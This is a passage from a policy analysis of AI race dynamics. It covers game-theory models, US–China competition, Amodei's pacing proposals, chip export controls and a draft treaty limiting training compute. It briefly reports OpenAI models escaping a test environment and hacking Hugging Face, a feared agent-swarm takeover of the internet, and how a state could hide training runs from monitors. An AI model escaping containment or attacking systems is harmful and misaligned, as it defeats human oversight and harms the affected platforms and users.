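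A second assumption is that a disaster harms every competitor equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every competitor's payoff in a disaster to zero. This fits a loss of control over an AI that no country can contain, but it fits less well if a poorly tested system mainly damages the state that deployed it, as in Han and colleagues' model. A rival that neglects safety would then bear more of the harm itself, and a law that binds only one state would be less dangerous to that state.

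Valuing a disaster at zero also means that it can never be worse than total defeat. If a state values a disaster at −1 and the other payoffs stay the same, the leader in the worked example can keep safety at 0.8 rather than 0.4, by the author's calculation. The follower has more to lose by taking the extra risk, so it needs a stronger reason to overtake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race, with an assumed 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or to pause. When the states are almost level and the expected harm from catastrophe is low, both race. When the expected harm is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In another case, called Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the follower races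 because it sees a chance to overtake. This case is the closest to what critics of national controls fear.

The authors argue that mutual restraint is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see advanced AI as dangerous, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. However, public worry is a weak guide to what a government would do if a rival were close behind. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

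*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In that model, players rush to deploy as they would if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. This is presumably because a state that expects its rival to go ahead gets little protection from holding back, since the same disaster would strike it anyway. If so, the conclusions differ because a worse disaster gives a state more reason to wait only when its restraint reduces the total danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can change the danger. When the risk is high enough in their model, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

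### Restraint early and restraint late

All teams in the 2013 model choose how careful to be only once, so a rival can overtake the leader at the moment the leader becomes more careful. A real follower needs time to catch up, and it learns partly by copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this process for two countries. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

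This gives the leader some room, and the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how the leader uses it. In Gan's main scenario, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for the 12 months and uses them for safety research. If the leader instead follows a rule that limits its monthly risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 per cent, but the global chance rises to 97 per cent. A rule that makes its researchers use an older AI model cuts the leader's own risk to 68 per cent and raises the global risk to 87 per cent.

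Those last two rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The rule about older models closely resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposed. Gan's result is therefore a reason for caution about adopting such a wait in one country while a capable rival keeps racing.

The scenario assumes a very high risk, a follower that learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and an end to the danger from both countries once either one reaches AI that surpasses human experts. Different assumptions could change the figures greatly, so the scenario does not prove that the wait would backfire. A more robust lesson is that a rule can lower the risk from a country's own laboratories and still raise the total risk, so a government that measures only the risk from its own laboratories could misjudge its policy.

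### Whether competition has loosened rules in practice

If fear of falling behind weakens safety, some governments and companies should already have relaxed their rules because of it. None of the three changes often cited as examples involved a state weakening a binding control on frontier models that was already in force.

The US administration cut its planned review of new models from 90 days to at most 30. R&D World interprets this as an attempt to stay close to American laboratories without slowing them while Chinese open-weight models advance quickly, but it quotes no official who gives competition with China as the reason. Another possible explanation is the speed of the American market, where a 90-day review would have lasted nearly two release cycles. The 90-day period appeared only in a draft, and the final order still tightened the rules, because there was no such review before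 June.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to existing digital laws, postponed the AI Act's binding requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the European Commission proposed the package in November 2025, it said it wanted to cut costs for European businesses and help them compete. Another stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

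The postponed duties cover uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, while the Act's duties for developers of frontier models took effect on schedule. The package also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The package shows that competitive pressure can help delay AI rules, but not that Europe relaxed its control of frontier models.

Anthropic's change of policy fits the race models best. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The commitment now depends explicitly on the company's lead, much as the leader's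 safety does in Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

But this was a company revising its own promise, and its closest competitors include other American laboratories. A national law that bound them all could relieve the pressure from domestic competitors, but not from those abroad. Anthropic has also tightened its rules, later adopting its voluntary 14-day wait.

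## The case that controls at home help rivals

In several of the race models, a leader that accepts a strict safety rule loses first place to a follower that does not. The Trump administration treats this as the main danger of regulating frontier AI. Its members usually make the case in short remarks, which fit together with those of others who share their premises:

1. The leading state gains large economic and military power. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (2026).
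2. The lead is short enough to lose. The United States is ahead and "must stay ahead", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).
3. A control slows only the developers who obey it. David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said in August that government approval of models before release was "gonna slow us down horribly".
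4. Rivals will not reciprocate. If American companies accept guardrails "and China does not", the outcome is "obvious", Representative Brian Fitzpatrick said in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*.
5. A strict national control therefore moves power to the less careful state. "China's gonna win if we do this," said Sacks, whom Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes at length.

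### Who holds this view

In his September statements, Trump was responding to a call from the AI industry. On 12 September Amodei asked developers to slow the pace of improvement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a coordinated slowdown. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen". On 14 September he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

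Trump took the same position to the United Nations on 22 September. More than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China had signed the request. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

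Yet the administration does not object to government power over developers as such. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump, in a post that called the existential threat a "hoax", also claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. His Commerce Department had used such power in June. He seems to object mainly to standing rules and to new bodies to apply them. The White House's proposed legislative framework would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

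Trump's position softened a little in November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Sacks makes a narrower objection, to controls on the release of models. Amodei and Hassabis had supported an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and expected models to wait for tests. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules to shut out smaller ones. The strength of his objection depends on how long approval takes. He compared the plan to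 drug and aircraft approvals, which he said take years. At the current pace of releases, a one-year approval would leave the public about seven models behind, compared with less than one under the administration's own 30-day review.

Fitzpatrick accepts that one-sided guardrails would help China, but he still wants Congress to act, and he wants the United States to bring its allies together and press its adversaries to accept the same rules. Amodei also accepts much of the argument. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks American companies would create a serious security risk if they slowed by more than their lead over China. A person can therefore accept the first two premises without rejecting controls.

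### Slowing development and restricting customers

Some people who oppose slower development are willing to restrict foreign customers. Other people oppose those restrictions but take no position on the pace of development. Their main argument is that a country gains influence when others use its systems. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that American operating systems, cloud services and financial services brought the country power because they became indispensable abroad. By the same reasoning, countries that built their economies on American AI would be more likely to adopt American technical standards, buy other American products and work with American researchers.

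The piece adds that AI developers benefit from scale, because with more users a developer gets more feedback for improving its model and other companies write more software that works with it. If Washington blocks legitimate foreign customers, they will buy from competitors, and new suppliers tend to survive even after the restrictions end. The piece accepts restrictions on rival states and on capabilities with clear military uses.

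That exception is harder to apply than it looks, because a rival can pass as an ordinary customer and distill the model. Influence through dependence comes partly from the power to cut customers off, but a government that uses this power gives them a reason to find another supplier.

None of this requires fast development. A state could slow the training of its next model while selling the current one to almost everyone, or race ahead and sell nothing abroad. Officials within the administration disagree on these questions. Lutnick cut off all foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, yet KJZZ reports that he favours selling American chips to China. Bessent, by contrast, says the United States will restrict sales of advanced chips there, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but warned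 that if the United States sold none, the Chinese would "make them themselves". The opinion piece raises the same concern about new suppliers of models.

| Holder | Slowing American development | Restricting access or sales abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Opposes it | His Commerce Department blocked foreign users in June; he would sell China only older chips |
| Bessent | Opposes it | Supports limits on advanced chips for China |
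| The American Conservative | Takes no position | Opposes limits on ordinary customers, accepts them for rivals |
| Amodei | Supports it, within the US lead | Supports chip limits on China; his company opposed the June order |

### Self-policing in place of law

The administration's main alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (its current term for AI), which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and ensure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator is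 to make a separate assessment. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

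The accord appeals to anyone who accepts the five premises, because it sets no waiting period for training or release and so should let the United States keep almost all of its lead. But it gives no outside body the power to stop a dangerous model. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

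The accord also relies on companies to restrain themselves in a race, which the administration says is too risky for a state to do. Fitzpatrick argued that companies ask for regulation because none wants to accept guardrails alone and lose to a competitor without them. Signing together may address this concern for the six large companies in the accord, since none of them has to act alone. But that helps only if each can see that the others are keeping their promises, which will be hard with no common auditor or test.

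Other measures are meant to protect the lead directly. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. At home, a new interagency Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of that date, according to Crowell & Moring.

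### What a lead is worth

The premise that a lead in AI brings power is more plausible for the economy than for war. A company with a better model can sell it at once. Armed forces must first obtain the model, run it on secure systems, connect it to their own data and equipment, and train people to use it. A lead of a few months could disappear during that work.

A lead in AI models probably turns into a practical advantage fastest in cyber operations, where the model does much of the work itself. A state that gets such a model first can repair its own systems, or break into a rival's, before the rival has a comparable model. Bessent made a version of this argument when he called American laboratories at the frontier "the best defense" against Chinese models. Where AI has to work with drones, ships or supply lines, the speed of procurement and training probably matters more than a few months'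 lead in models.

The leading state's military also doesn't always use its leading models. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier out of defence systems. The administration otherwise wants fast military adoption, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Release controls can exempt the military, so the military argument counts mainly against development controls.

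Faster adoption can also be a liability. The Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in major military decisions, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

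Defenders of the premise can reply that a state does not need to know exactly how a lead will benefit it. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage before a rival catches up. That is possible, but developers are also most likely to lose control of their models when AI is improving itself rapidly. Anyone who relies on rapid self-improvement to show that a short lead is decisive should also give more weight to the safety risk.

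### Whether a control slows only those who obey

Trump's case against controls is harder to make if the United States is leading "by a lot", as he said in November, because a country that far ahead should be able to delay briefly and stay ahead. He could answer that delays accumulate and that the lead has been shrinking. Both answers are reasonable, but they support limiting the total delay rather than rejecting every control.

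A more serious objection is that slower American progress would slow China too. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an essay by a scholar of technology and international relations, argues that Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models because they have much less computing power. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who compares the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis.

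Copying alone will not take a follower past the leader, but it can bring the follower level, and a slower leader gives it more time to catch up, as in Gan's model of two countries. China can also make some progress without copying. The American Conservative cites reports that a Chinese model released in June, trained on Chinese chips, may match Mythos in cybersecurity. If those reports are accurate, China depends less on distillation than it did. Distillation therefore weakens the claim that a control would put China ahead, but not the claim that it would shrink the American lead.

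### Whether China would hold back

Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. The Conversation essay notes that Beijing introduced its first major AI rules in 2021. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September for a "consensus-based global governance framework", and Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The claim that China would never reciprocate is therefore too strong.

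It is also too early to say that China would slow down. Its existing rules would not stop a laboratory from training a stronger model, and it did not sign the September call for binding measures. VOA reported in mid-November that a planned channel for sharing warnings of serious AI incidents was not yet working. A government with no intention of slowing down could still make the statements China has made, because they don't require it to give up anything.

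The United States has done little to test the premise either. Trump rejected binding international control before there was any agreement for China to accept or refuse. The joint guardrails could test the premise better if they include limits that each side can check.

### The danger from American laboratories

The argument assumes that China is the less careful state and that its gain is the larger danger. The Conversation essay disputes the second assumption, arguing that an unregulated American industry is a greater threat to the United States than a surge in Chinese capability. It cites an Anthropic report of 10 September on foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, who used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud and to support weapons development. A rival can misuse an American model without building one, so adversaries may also get part of what the United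 States gains from a stronger model.

American models have also caused harm without help from any foreign state. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack contradicts Bessent's statement in November that "any SI-based attack" comes from foreign, mostly Chinese models.

Sacks's better reply is that some of these dangers are legitimate worries but companies exaggerate them. In May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, he said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. The attack shows that leaving American developers alone creates a security risk, which the five premises leave out. It does not show that catastrophe is likely, and a supporter of the administration could still think this risk is smaller than the danger of Chinese leadership in AI.

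## The case for widening a lead and spending it on safety

Dario Amodei shares the Trump administration's fear of a Chinese lead in AI, but he thinks American laboratories are a danger too. He argues that the United States can slow down by as much as it is ahead, and that if it needs longer, it has to slow China as well. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of 2 December 2026, likewise argues that if fully automated AI development is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down in parallel.

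### How much time Amodei wants

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

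Amodei's remedy, which he calls pacing, is to slow the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and their governments would seek whatever agreement they could reach with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

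The present lead is too short for that. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if the United States used up its whole lead, it would gain a year at most, unless China slowed too. In May, Anthropic argued that action against smuggled chips and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, about as much time as Amodei asked for in September.

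But a country that spends a 12-month lead on safety no longer has that lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Amodei also urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees an unresolved tension in his asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The United States can do both only if controls on China add to the lead faster than restraint at home reduces it.

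### What developers would have to do

The second essay sets out five principles for federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), in the Greek technology press, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe them as follows:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models, including models they train or use only internally.
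2. Government agencies or licensed outside companies test the most advanced models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. If a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, the law allows a halt to its training or deployment.

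The fourth and fifth principles are development controls, and the fifth could cause the longer delay. The fourth's waiting period ends on a known date unless a qualified agency extends it, but a halt under the fifth would presumably last until the safeguards caught up. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules.

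Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to stop AI development from speeding itself up out of control, and to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. He calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's models cannot yet do it but may be able to in the near future.

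Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The wait covers only research on making future models more capable, and exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Safety research can be hard to separate from capability research, because making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a more capable product.

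The company has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

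Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. By his own estimate, that is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. But a delay at one company does not set the country back that much, because its American competitors can maintain the lead. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The country gives up part of its lead only if all its leading developers slow down, and competition among them is one reason Amodei wants a law.

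OpenAI supports pacing in general terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI made a similar promise to let in outside evaluators. After the second essay, Common Dreams judged that Amodei's proposals were more detailed and set more explicit limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

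Amodei opposes a ban. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because the benefits are large and because he believes developers can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. His answer would show how much he opposes a halt because of China and how much because he is confident that Anthropic can build such systems safely.

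### How the United States would slow China

The other half of the plan restricts what Chinese laboratories can obtain. A ban on selling advanced chips limits how much they can train now, and a ban on selling chipmaking equipment makes it harder for China to produce its own chips. Amodei would also cut off remote access from China to data centres abroad, because laboratories can train on rented chips just as they can on chips they own. Better security at American developers would protect model weights and unpublished methods. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress. Kumari reports that he thinks such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

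Distillation is harder to stop. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Decoder reported. Even if distillation were blocked completely, rivals could learn from the leader in other ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions published research, espionage, and efficiency gains that American laboratories have already demonstrated.

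The Trump administration rejects the slowdown but has begun trying to widen the lead. In November, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department issued the interim rule on chips that Chinese developers rent in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group calls it the department's biggest technology control of Trump's second term, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. The rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where there is a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in foreign factories. On 23 November the department separately restricted exports to seven South-East Asian entities, including one it had been investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

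Rhodium Group estimated the ratio between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms under two policies. Under the first, Trump treats computing power as part of a wider bargain with China and lets Chinese firms rent it from large American cloud companies. Under the second, the US government strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips.

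| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In 2027 the ratio depends mostly on American policy, since strict controls double it from 6 to 12. By 2030 it depends at least as much on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. The ratio also depends on what one counts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* already puts the American advantage at about 16 to 1, perhaps because it leaves out computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

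Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power equated to a lead of one to two years. If every doubling adds the same amount of time, going from a sixfold to a twelvefold advantage would add only about four to seven months. That would be useful, but Amodei's plan needs roughly that much or more on top of the present lead, so chip controls alone might not be enough.

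### Whether chip controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, and others who play down recursive self-improvement argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry, while continued sales would keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia earns money from those sales, but the argument could still be right.

In Rhodium Group's figures, strict controls leave the United States further ahead than the looser policy does, whether Chinese chip production grows slowly or quickly. But if the controls themselves turn slow growth into fast growth, strict controls with fast growth should be compared with the looser policy with slow growth, and the US lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 in both cases. On those assumptions, the controls would give the United States a larger lead for a few years before 2030. After that, China's larger chip industry could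 put the United States in a weaker position than if it had kept selling chips to China.

China's recent behaviour suggests that American policy alone does not determine whether China depends on American chips. When the United States was willing to sell H200 chips, China avoided them to develop its own industry. It may have learned from earlier American controls not to rely on such chips, in which case selling more now would not easily undo the damage. But Chinese developers have kept renting American chips abroad, so they still depend on them to some extent, and looser controls would be meant to preserve that dependence.

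The case for widening a lead also depends on how soon the danger comes. If full recursive self-improvement arrives within a few years and gives the first country to achieve it a decisive advantage, it makes sense to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in return for a larger lead now. The long-term loss matters more if the effects build up gradually. Rhodium Group considers this the fundamental question in the dispute over controls, and nobody can answer it yet.

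China can also retaliate directly. It supplies rare earths, which are metals used in missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data centre components. If Beijing cut off those components, an attempt to widen the computing lead could instead slow data centre construction in the United States.

### Whether the policy serves those who propose it

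In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The company was preparing to go public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. A rule that slows everyone equally benefits the company in first place because its rivals find it harder to catch up. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Measures against distillation would also protect Anthropic's product.

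Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's own sacrifices very well. Tech Trenches notes that the only evidence for the original and new pretraining dates comes from the company's documents. Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches believes the delay is real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the news spread, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

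Other parts of the proposal would burden Anthropic. Its own wait would grow from 14 days to at least 60, and it would face stricter state laws and the threat of lawsuits even if it complied with federal rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would more likely ask for a single federal standard and immunity for those who meet it. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up a good part of a several-month lead when it held back Mythos from February to June. The proposal is therefore not simply a list of what Anthropic would want for itself, though this does not show that Amodei's motives are pure.

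The risk to smaller companies depends on who falls under the rules. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told readers that rules for developers with "armies of lawyers" would let incumbents keep out competitors. A company far from the frontier would not have to wait before using a new model, but one close to catching up would, just when speed mattered most to it. The law could therefore protect the current leaders even if it exempted most of the industry.

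### Whether the regulator can be trusted

Le Pogam's other objection is that the plan has a single point of failure, the officials who could stop a model. He complains that Amodei writes at length about how to make AI behave but says nothing about how to keep the officials from misbehaving. Under the proposal, an agency could block a model or extend a waiting period, and it might also be able to stop a training run. It could use each of these powers to delay a company that had displeased the president as easily as one with a dangerous model.

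The June order, which rested on disputed powers, shows that this worry is reasonable, but also that having no AI law offers little protection. A statute with public thresholds and a right of appeal could give officials less discretion than they have now. Amodei describes his proposal as "an early outline", and much would depend on who set the thresholds and what an agency had to show before it extended a wait.

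thezvi has nearly the opposite fear, that the rules would be too weak. He supports risk reports and outside tests but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a reluctant company could not satisfy on paper. As an example he cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose leaving officials less to decide for now. Like Amodei, they want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks, but they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They would first define the level of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes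 further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would use up less of the lead than a compulsory wait, though it also relies on someone noticing in time that developers have crossed the threshold.

### Whether a wider lead feeds the race

According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War" playbook aimed at China. It accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A state newspaper has obvious reasons to attack export controls, but the plan does depend on China falling further behind while the United States decides how to use the time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should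 assume that the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

*Racing to the Precipice* models the level of safety a leader can maintain as the capability gap divided by enmity. If chip controls doubled both the gap and the enmity, the leader could maintain no more safety than before. Nobody has measured how much chip controls add to enmity between the two governments, so the model shows only that this could happen.

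The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using the Subversion case, in which only the leader pauses, from Roussel and colleagues' model. It argues that the follower stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. It adds that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips but one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. This seems a fair complaint about emphasis, but chips still matter, because a follower with no realistic chance of overtaking has less reason to race.

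Supporters reply that a large lead makes agreement more likely. Fist and colleagues expect it to give the United States more leverage in international talks, and Anthropic said it would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. Trump and Xi still met at the Shenzhen summit after Commerce issued its November rule just beforehand, which is slight evidence that controls do not immediately end talks. But the summit produced no detailed limits on AI, so it is a weak test of whether China would accept real limits under tighter controls.

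China may also see only the export controls, the half of the plan aimed at it. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* expects both parties to support stronger export controls in the new Congress, but doubts that a strong AI safety law could pass. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If Congress passes only the export controls, the United States will have a wider lead and no obligation to spend any of it on safety. Chinese officials could then easily argue that the purpose was always to slow China.

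## The case for controls that bind rivals too

If a rival accepts the same restraint, most of the loss a state suffers by acting alone disappears. In the worked example based on *Racing to the Precipice*, a common standard left both states better off than no law. Some supporters of strong controls therefore look for ways to bind the rival too, either by agreement or by making their own country's restraint depend on the rival's. Either approach works only if a state can tell what its rival's laboratories are doing.

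### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country.

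The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

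Verification would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones and few factories make them. Governments would trace existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory onwards. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of this checking.

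The 16-chip allowance leaves some room for cheating. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the forbidden level of training compute, but only about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. A state could hide a modest training run in a cluster of legal size. To hide a large one, it would have to link many such clusters, and each extra site would raise the risk of discovery.

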